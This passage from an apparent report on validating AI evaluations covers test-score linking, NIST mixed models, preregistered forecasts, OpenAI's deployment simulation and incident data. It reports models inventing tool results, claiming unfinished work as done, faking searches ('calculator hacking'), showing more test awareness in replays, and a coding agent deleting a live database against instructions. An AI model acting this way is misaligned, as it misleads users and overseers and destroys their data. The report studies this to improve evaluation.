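Suppose model A has an ability of 1.0 in the old analysis and model B has an ability of 0.3 in the new one. B is the stronger model, but it looks weaker because its test was harder. On an item of difficulty 0 in its own test, A succeeds 73% of the time and B only 57%. On the common scale, B's ability is 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5, so it would succeed on A's item 82% of the time. B's item has a difficulty of 1.2 on that scale, so A would succeed on it only 45% of the time.

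If the items differ in discrimination, the two analyses can also differ in the size of their units. The evaluator then has to match the spread of the shared items' difficulties as well as their average.

Evaluators can also give both tests to the same models. This is less practical in schools because pupils, unlike saved models, learn between exams. The method works only while someone can still run the old models under the old conditions, so an outside tester who had a checkpoint for two weeks will probably have to rely on shared items.

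*Every Eval Ever* includes a small demonstration of item response theory, using the simpler formula that omits *a*. The team fitted it separately to three tests, including 198 graduate-level science questions answered by 69 models and 63 word puzzles attempted by 46, and found the word puzzles generally harder. But the paper describes no step that links the three scales, so the puzzles may have been harder only relative to the models that attempted them.

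### When the link fails

A leaked item can distort the whole scale. If the later models had seen item 3 in training, its new difficulty might be −1.5 instead of 0.3, which would make its shift between the two analyses 3.0. The average shift would rise from 1.2 to 1.8 and model B's ability from 1.5 to 2.1, so the evaluator would expect B to succeed on A's item 89% of the time instead of 82%. Here the leak is easy to spot because item 3's shift differs from those of the other two items. If all three items had leaked to a similar degree, their shifts would be similar, and the evaluator would see what looked like an improvement in the models' ability.

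Shared items must therefore stay secret for longer than ordinary ones. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST started a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its datasets from model developers for this reason. Such secrecy conflicts with publishing every item. Jiang and colleagues suggest withholding some items or releasing them after a delay.

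The formula also gives each model a single ability, although many tests draw on several. Jiang and colleagues found four groups of items in the MMLU-Pro results that seemed to require different skills, such as multi-step quantitative work and recalling facts. If the new version of a test has more quantitative items than the old one, a model that is good at mathematics will appear to have improved overall. Fitting a separate scale for each skill can help, but each scale then needs its own shared items.

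The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that an agent test measures a model together with its scaffold, so the estimated ability partly reflects the scaffold. A link between scores on two tests will be misleading if the evaluator upgraded the scaffold at the same time as the items.

The method also needs enough models. In the example above, ten models in each group would leave a standard error of about 0.5 on the shift of 1.2, even in the ideal case where the analyst knows every model's ability and those abilities match the items' difficulties. The true shift could plausibly be from 0.2 to 2.2. Seventy models in each group would narrow the range to 0.8 to 1.6.

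For a popular exam, that many models is realistic. Jiang and colleagues repeatedly drew 72 models at random from a pool of 122 and recalculated simpler measures of the MMLU-Pro items' difficulty and discrimination. The results correlated with their original estimates at 0.99 and 0.97. They caution that models with shared training data or a common ancestor aren't independent, so 72 models provide less information than 72 unrelated test-takers would. Tests of dangerous capabilities probably have results from far fewer models, because evaluators may run them on only a handful and keep the items private.

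### NIST's mixed models

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST report AI 800-3, starts from a related ambiguity about what a score estimates. A score can estimate benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark, or generalized accuracy, which is how well the model would do on all the similar questions that someone might have asked. The second estimate is less certain because the choice of questions involves some luck.

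They estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer, log(P/(1 − P)), equal the model's ability plus an effect for the question. This is the item response formula with a = 1, since the question's effect is its difficulty with the sign reversed. The analysis treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population. The researchers applied the approach to 22 models on three benchmarks.

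NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the uncertainty estimates. The common method averages the scores and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. Its intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions. They are valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, but a well-specified mixed model gives narrower intervals and requires more assumptions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population, so a ranking on one benchmark may not hold on a new set of similar questions.

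The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks, solving word problems about tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on the table problems varied more between questions and less between attempts than on the logic task. An evaluator with time for more runs would therefore do better to add new table problems and repeat the existing logic questions.

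Generalized accuracy would make two versions of a test comparable without shared items if both were random samples from the same population of questions. New versions seldom meet this condition, because their designers usually want them to be harder. The population also consists of questions like those in the benchmark, which may be quite unlike what users ask.

### Fields that validation needs

To check an urgent evaluation against what happened later, a researcher needs to know which decision the test informed, which safeguards were in force, what outcome was predicted and which system people went on to use. A general schema may not have fields for this information. The published field lists for version 0.2.2 of Every Eval Ever have no dedicated field for the decision, the safeguards or the predicted outcome, and they cover only part of what is needed to identify the system. Later versions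 may differ, because version 0.2.2 was still under discussion in July 2026, when the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* listed 79 open comments on it.

| Information | Nearest fields in version 0.2.2 | What validation would need |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Free-form details only | The choice made, its date and the result that would have changed it |
| Safeguards | Generation settings, tools and test environment | Which protections were on during the test and which were on at release |
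| Predicted outcome | Free-form details only | The event, its expected rate, the period and the exposure |
| Deployed system | Model name and the service running it | A code that changes whenever the model or its safeguards change |

The gaps exist partly because the project included a field only if an existing framework or published result already reported it, and evaluators hardly ever publish a predicted outcome. Reuel and colleagues include a field for a link to a preregistration, a plan that researchers file before a study, but 0.0% of the benchmarks in their collection have it filled in.

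Identifying the deployed system may be the hardest part. Some model names include a date and others don't, so two checkpoints can easily share a name. The schema also doesn't yet support products that pass requests between several models, although its maintainers plan to add this. One reviewer proposed a mandatory field for the type of deployment, but it would show only whether the model ran locally or through an online service, with a link to any public weights. Validation would need something closer to the unique identifiers on medical devices.

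Evaluators can record the four missing items without waiting for a new schema. Records have slots called additional_details for extra information, and the Drupal project, which makes website software, plans to store its own fields there. Contributors enter plain text in these slots under labels they choose, so one tester might write "safeguards: off" and another "helpful-only model" for much the same condition. To avoid this, a group of evaluators could agree on labels and permitted values for the four items and check their records with their own validator.

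An archive could insist on complete records of urgent evaluations because there are few of them, and the staff who run them know which decision each one is for and can ask the developer about the safeguards. Many existing records lack even the temperature, but most of those are copies of published scores, made by people who had no way to find out the settings. The identifier may not be available until release, and the outcome will come later still. Both can go into separate records that refer back to the test, which also leaves the original prediction unchanged.

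## Fixing a prediction before release and checking it afterwards

A score of "72% correct" describes a model's answers to one set of questions. It is not a prediction about what will happen after release, so later events can't prove it right or wrong. A rating of "high risk" is compatible with almost any outcome, even though it seems to be a prediction. If a year passes without harm, the people who gave the rating can say that the safeguards worked or that a year was too short.

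To check either one against events, someone first has to state what outcome it implies, at what rate, for which system and users, and over what period. That forecast is a frozen prediction if they fix it before anyone looks at the outcome data.

### Rewriting a vague judgement

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, concludes that GPT-5.5 has a "low propensity for severe misalignment" when the company's own staff use it. The card supports this judgement with a test in which OpenAI replayed old coding sessions with the new model, and an automated monitor rated 0.01% of the results at severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes severity 3 as behaviour a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

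A checkable version might read:

> The April version of the monitor will flag 10 in every 100,000 final turns at severity 3 or above (90% interval: 3 to 30) when OpenAI staff use GPT-5.5 as a coding agent between 1 May and 31 July 2026, with the safeguards in force on 1 May. OpenAI will grade 200,000 randomly chosen turns and publish the count by 31 August.

The rate comes from OpenAI, and the rest of the example is invented. In 200,000 turns, the interval corresponds to between 6 and 60 flags, so 25 flags would fit the prediction and 90 would count against it. The interval is wider than sampling error requires because staff may start using the model for different work. Naming the safeguards also matters, because a developer who reads an alarming forecast may add a filter, and the forecast will then look wrong because somebody acted on it.

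One miss doesn't discredit a forecaster, since a 90% interval should miss the outcome one time in ten. Checking whether the intervals are well calibrated takes many predictions.

### Registering a forecast and scoring it

Preregistration means filing a dated record of the forecasts, the outcome measure and the planned analysis before seeing the outcomes. This stops an analyst from picking the outcome or time window that makes the result look best, and medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same reason. The plan also needs a scoring rule, a formula for grading each forecast once the outcome is known.

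Williams and colleagues used the log-likelihood in their study of OpenAI's models. If a forecaster predicts that a share p of replies will be bad, and graders then find K bad replies in a sample of N, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

and lower is better. The first term penalises forecasts that are too low, because they make the bad replies look improbable. The second penalises forecasts that are too high, because they make the good replies look improbable.

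If graders find 20 bad replies in 100,000, a prediction of 20 scores 190.3, where lower is better. A prediction of 10 scores 194.2, 40 scores 196.5, and 1 scores 231.3. On average, forecasters get the best score by giving the rate they expect, so they gain nothing by reporting a higher or lower one.

As a side effect, the rule penalises the same proportional error more heavily when the behaviour is common. At the rates in the OpenAI study, the penalty for predicting half the true rate of misreported tool results is about four times the penalty for predicting a twentieth of the true rate of extremist content. The score measures how well someone forecast the counts and does not account for how much each kind of failure matters.

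### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They take conversations that users had with the current model, pick user messages at random, and delete everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply. Because the conversations are an ordinary sample of past use, the share of bad replies can serve directly as a forecast.

Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The team adds any new kinds to the list and freezes a grader for each category. A grader is a set of instructions for another model, GPT-5 Thinking, to label the last reply in each conversation. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real replies, and the team compares each category's rate with its rate in the replies generated before release.

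The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the versions that reason before answering. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 categories. Eleven cover objectionable content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and the other nine mostly cover deceptive or evasive behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

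The team compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. The other starts from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test that the company already uses in release decisions, made up of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Its scores are failure rates on hard cases, so the team had to convert them into rates in ordinary use. For each category they fitted

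log q = α log x + β

where x is a model's failure rate on the test and q is its rate in real use. They estimated α and β from the three earlier models and then put in GPT-5.4's test result.

Other evaluators could convert their own scores this way if they had outcomes for earlier models, but three points are very few for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the test's prompts about non-violent crime, so the formula predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4. For harassment, however, the converted score was closer to the real rate than the simulation's prediction was.

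### What "outcome-blinded" covered

The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which was before GPT-5.4's release, according to the paper. But the measurement window was to open seven days after release and opened on 12 March, which implies a release date of 5 March. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The team then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

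"Outcome-blinded" therefore means that the team made the April forecasts without seeing the results they were predicting. The categories, measurement window, hypotheses and scoring rule did not change from March. But the April forecasts came after the release, so nobody could have used them to decide whether to release the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered" and leaves out the April revision.

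The blinding also didn't cover two corrections that the team made after seeing the outcomes. It had miscalculated the forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, and it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. The paper reports the results at each stage, as p-values, where a small value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a good result:

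| Forecasts | Simulation against the previous rate | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| April, outcome-blinded | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts could have informed the release, and they didn't significantly beat either alternative. The p-value for the final comparison with Challenging Prompts is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say that readers shouldn't treat the result as confirmatory because of the late corrections. Without the registration, an outsider couldn't have seen how much the results depended on one mistyped number.

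### How good the forecasts were

When the real rate of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

Those percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 out of 13 for Challenging Prompts. The forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues presents them as results of the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. Of those four, the simulation got all of them right and Challenging Prompts got two. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremism, where it found no failures in any model and so couldn't predict a change in either direction. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

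The forecast rates also correlated with the real ones at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and model. This makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

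This is why the comparison with the previous rate is the most demanding one. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The team calculated the p-value of 0.66 by assuming that each category's difference was equally likely to favour either method. Under that assumption, about two thirds of the possible combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed result did. The study therefore does not support the hypothesis that the simulation predicts better than assuming no change.

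A few categories show where the average comes from. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
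| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows an impressive forecast of a threefold rise, which the previous rate would have missed. The last row shows the worst failure, a forecast that was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Fabricated facts worsened the average even more than calculator hacking did because they are so common.

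Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine that changed less. That describes its strengths fairly, but nobody knows before release which categories will change. Going by the paper's rounded figures, the April forecasts were at least 1.5-fold above or below GPT-5.2's real rates in eight categories. Five of those rates then moved in the predicted direction, while harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking moved the opposite way.

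Most of the large errors seem to have come from the simulator. The team tested this by having GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations, which removed any difference in what users were asking. Large gaps between simulated and real rates remained, probably because the simulation ran the model through different software from the live product. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed the suspected cause and now compares simulations of the new and old models, so that a bias common to both cancels out.

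Usage also changes over time. While a single model was in use, the rates often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions at the same time. Using only the most recent conversations would probably help.

### Shared graders and missing harms

A criterion should be measured independently of the forecast, but this one is only partly independent because the same automated graders score both the forecast and the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader wrongly flags 40 harmless replies in every 100,000. If the simulation contains 5 truly bad replies per 100,000 and real use contains 10, the graded rates are 45 and 50. The forecast then appears to be only about 10% too low, even though the true rate in real use is twice the true rate in the simulation.

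Such false flags do occur. OpenAI traced a poor result for GPT-5.5 on hate to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. It also suspected that removing personal details from conversations made some replies look like fabricated facts, and it says the grader for that category has relatively low precision, meaning many of its flags are wrong. Shared errors can't explain everything, since the graders exposed the 21-fold miss. But agreement between the two rates would be stronger evidence if people, or at least an unrelated model, had graded a sample of the real replies.

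Replacing the grader between forecast and outcome can also make the forecast hard to check. In April 2026 OpenAI forecast that 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 turns would violate its harassment policy before other safeguards acted. By July it had changed the simulation so much that it called a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts infeasible. The July forecast for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 8.6 in 100,000. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference between them on harassment, so most of the apparent sixfold drop presumably comes from the change in method. To keep a forecast checkable, a developer has to preserve the old graders and sampling code until it has measured the outcome, and run them alongside any improved version.

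The outcome is also a model behaviour rather than a harm. The rate of replies that reinforce a user's delusions doesn't measure how many users, if any, became more ill. Two models with the same rate could do very different amounts of harm if one fails mostly with vulnerable people.

Severe misuse is nearly absent from the data. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The study also left out temporary chats, business accounts, the developer API, conversations with attached files, and anyone who hadn't let OpenAI use their data. People planning serious misuse may well be more common in some of those groups.

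The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The team predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies, or about 20 of the 700,000 sampled, and found none. The conclusion depends on the audit being able to detect anything that appeared at least ten times. The only evidence for this is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where it was fairly common.

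### Simulating agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can act, because the files and websites it used have since changed and an untested model shouldn't have access to live systems. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. This simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a way to look up past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. They then used a model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had them, about the rate expected from guessing.

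OpenAI has used simulation to forecast how its models will behave inside the company. The simulation predicted more severity 3 behaviour for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports increases of similar size in real internal use. This is encouraging, but the company gave no numbers that others could use to score the forecast.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 replayed tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's at severity 3 or above. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. In the earlier chat study, GPT-5.2's rates were below 0.02% in both simulated and real conversations. The comparison between Astra's replays and the original sessions is imperfect because several older models produced those sessions.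 The gap in flagged runs between Astra and Sol was also about as large in tasks where neither model showed such awareness. Still, a forecast for real use is harder to trust if the model shows this awareness more often in replays than in real use.

### Using public conversations

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply, and compared the misalignment rates found by grading those replies with the rates in real use.

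The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Williams and colleagues ran a similar comparison with three models and found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat also identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These forecasts are rough, but they are more useful to outsiders than to OpenAI, because outsiders usually can't look up the previous model's real rates.

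Predictions based on WildChat are much less accurate for behaviour linked to tools and long tasks. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. The WildChat conversations are old and short. Two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it. The average error rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold for misaligned behaviour but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, probably because a grader needs the reasoning to know that the model was unsure.

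They also ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, the two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.97. But this compares one test with another and uses no data on how the other developers' models behave in real use. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may be "marking its own homework". A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

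### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to estimate the risk of failures that don't occur during a test. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question it refuses once has some small chance of getting a harmful answer another time. The researchers call this chance the question's elicitation probability. A test may produce no harmful answers and still show which questions came closest to getting one.

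The method extrapolates from those questions. As the number of questions n grows, the highest elicitation probability p among them tends to grow, and the researchers found that −log p shrinks roughly as a power of n. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of one in a million and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in questions divides the exponent of 10 by 1.5, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent is −2.67 for 10,000 questions, a probability of about 0.2%, and −1.78 for 100,000 questions, or about 1.7%. In practice the method fits the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

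Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written questions for each. When they extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake here, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

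Even a margin as wide as a factor of ten may be enough to separate a failure that will probably occur in the first week from one that probably won't occur in a year. The forecasts depend on only ten of the test questions, so they are sensitive to which questions are in the test. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence. This takes less compute than sampling thousands of full answers, but it misses answers that give the same instructions in different words.

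The larger problem is the assumption that the test questions and the later ones come from the same source. In these experiments they did, because the "deployment" was a bigger batch of questions from the same generator. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and real users find new uses for a more capable model. Deployment simulation could supply more realistic questions for ordinary use. To reach rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. They concede that even this would not work if a new model can do things that nobody asked of the old one, because nothing in the old conversations would prompt the failure.

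## Collecting outcomes after release

OpenAI could check the forecasts from its deployment simulation because it also had access to its models' conversations after release. Most other evaluators lack such records and have to rely on what developers publish, news reports, or their own studies to find out what happened. Many of these sources give the number of events but not the amount of use that produced them.

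### Why counts mislead

Suppose model A has 5 recorded incidents in 1 million conversations and model B has 50 in 100 million. B's incident rate is a tenth of A's (0.5 per million conversations against 5), but someone who compared only the counts would think B was more dangerous.

The share of incidents that anyone records matters too, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. In effect,

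recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose half of A's incidents become public because A is a consumer chatbot, but only one in a hundred of B's do because companies use it internally. The true rates are then 10 per million for A and 50 per million for B, and the ranking reverses. Comparing one model's rate over time is safer, as long as the share of incidents recorded stays about the same.

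The exposure must also include only use in which the harm could have happened. For a question about chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues limit the denominator to conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask how many of these conversations have the chatbot encouraging the behaviour or failing to discourage it. Dividing by all conversations would make a model look safe merely because most people use it for something else.

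Outsiders rarely have these denominators. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) explain in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that the company hosting a model processes its traffic, and the company that builds an application on it receives that application's usage data. The model's developer may be neither of these companies. If people download a model and run it on their own hardware, collecting usage data at scale is very hard. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by asking hosts for the total volume of use, broken down by industry and region.

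### Sources of outcome data

| Source | Who holds it | What creates a record | What it misses | Usual delay | Best use as a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Developers, hosts, application companies | Every use, with a grader flagging bad replies | What users do afterwards | Days or weeks | How often a model misbehaves |
| Misuse reports | Developers and platforms | A detection or a complaint | Misuse that nobody detects | Minutes to months | Which kinds of misuse occur |
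| Incident databases | Public bodies, non-profits, universities | Usually a news story | Minor, private and slow harms | A day to several months | Whether a kind of failure occurs at all |
| Trials and field studies | Researchers | A measurement planned in advance | Rare events and newer models | Months | Effects on what people can do |

Usage records come closest to a complete count, but a developer who sees that a model gave bad medical advice usually can't tell whether the user followed it.

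The number of misuse cases a company reports depends on how hard it looks for them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that counts of banned accounts partly reflect how much the company invests in detection, so bans can rise while misuse falls. Online platforms may also receive several complaints about one incident. Detection can be slow even when the evidence is in the company's own files. For example, Anthropic found the January break-in only in August.

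### What incident databases record

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mostly from news reports. By October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked the database's records of self-driving cars against the much fuller reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. These companies must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year.

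Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database gained at most 4 incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. Part of the mismatch is probably because the database included some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. But anyone relying on the database would have missed most of the changes in California's figures.

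The mileage data also changed the interpretation. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. The fall wasn't statistically significant, so it is only a hint that the cars were getting safer.

Reporting delays varied widely by type of incident. Reports of self-driving car incidents arrived an average of 170 days after the event. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), the median delay since 2021 was one day. A few very late reports can raise an average much more than a median, so the true difference may be smaller than it looks.

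Relying on the news also affects which harms appear in incident databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up slowly and rarely produces an event that anyone reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) says databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The paper linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, which could reflect risk, heavy use, press attention or all three.

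The databases don't cover the same things either. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, groups news stories automatically and includes hazards as well as incidents. AIAAIC includes controversies. The MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels records from the AI Incident Database, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

Even within one database, entries can cover vastly different numbers of cases. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for their self-harm question, they found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 concerned individuals, and three were broader accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Those three presumably account for nearly all of the apparent increase in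 cases. The remaining three reported safety tests that had drawn out harmful answers, so a researcher who used these entries to validate a safety test would partly be comparing it with other tests.

NIST's report on monitoring suggests why the records are in this state. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and the three workshops, which brought together experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from outside government. The report describes information sharing as immature. Developers often don't know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them, and activity logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent. Participants didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The report also cites a finding that each incident database uses its own criteria, and one participant complained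 that incident monitoring was "so dependent on news coverage". These are experts' views, sorted into themes, so they show what problems exist but not how common each is.

Incident records are more useful for checking whether a test covers the right failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) assembles 487 records of events involving AI agents, merging reports of the same event. It compares them with InjecAgent, a test of whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack an agent. All 1,054 of InjecAgent's cases involve an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records describe failures that no attacker triggered. Passing every InjecAgent case therefore wouldn't rule out a failure like one in the registry, in which a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything.

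The registry can't be used to calculate failure rates, as Kumar and colleagues stress. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records in which a fully autonomous generative system acted and in 8% of those involving assistants. But a far larger share of the autonomous-system records came from real use rather than researchers' demonstrations, and nobody knows how many agents of either kind were running.

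### Comparing self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have better outcome data than almost any other AI system, but comparing them is still difficult. Lin and colleagues start with California's disengagement reports, which count how often a test car's automated system stops driving or a human takes over. A company can lower its count by testing on easy roads. The reports also left out private-road testing and some driving in other states. California has since changed the rules, so a trend that spans the change might reflect only the new definitions. The state describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison between companies.

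The federal regulator NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, which are closer to the outcome that matters. But early reports may be incomplete or unverified, several reports may describe the same crash, and the reports don't include the miles driven.

In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues divided the number of crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis by the miles the taxis had driven. Over 7.14 million miles up to October 2023, the taxis were in 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. That is about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 20 over the same distance. The percentage reduction is large, but three crashes are too few to show much about particular kinds of crash.

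A follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and separated crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the follow-up found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Waymo has since published data up to June 2026, covering 271.3 million miles. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about three where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles to test separately for a difference in deaths.

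Both rates are higher than in the first study, but this doesn't show that Waymo's cars got worse, because the service has expanded to new cities and the benchmark now gives more weight to the areas where the cars drive most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a company that drove mainly in Phoenix could look three times as safe as one that drove mainly in San Francisco without driving any better.

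The human benchmark is also adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction about 74%. The conclusion would be the same, but it might have changed if the difference had been smaller.

Comparisons can also go wrong when two rates count different things. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the national crash rate would make it look worse than it is. Similar mistakes are easy to make with chatbots, where one study may count bad replies and another may count conversations that contain any.

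Waymo's published rates also pool all software releases, although the company decides whether each one is safe enough before putting it on the road. A good overall rate supports the approval process as a whole but doesn't show whether any particular approval was right. Chatbot developers would have the same problem if they pooled outcomes across model versions.

Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making such comparisons first write an evaluation contract, a statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. Suppose a developer claims that its new coding agent destroys users' data less often than the old one. The contract would define what counts as destroying data and give the number of sessions in which each agent could have deleted something. It would state which customers and permissions the claim covers and how deletions are detected. It would also specify who can see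 the data and check the analysis, since the operator usually has the best records and an interest in the result. Waymo partly addresses this conflict of interest by publishing its mileage and the identifiers of its crash reports so others can redo the calculations, though they must still rely on Waymo for the mileage.

The contract is only a concept so far, and Lin and colleagues don't test whether it improves conclusions. Their advice that developers should decide what to measure before deployment still seems sound, because developers may be unable to reconstruct the exposure later.

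### Novices in a real laboratory

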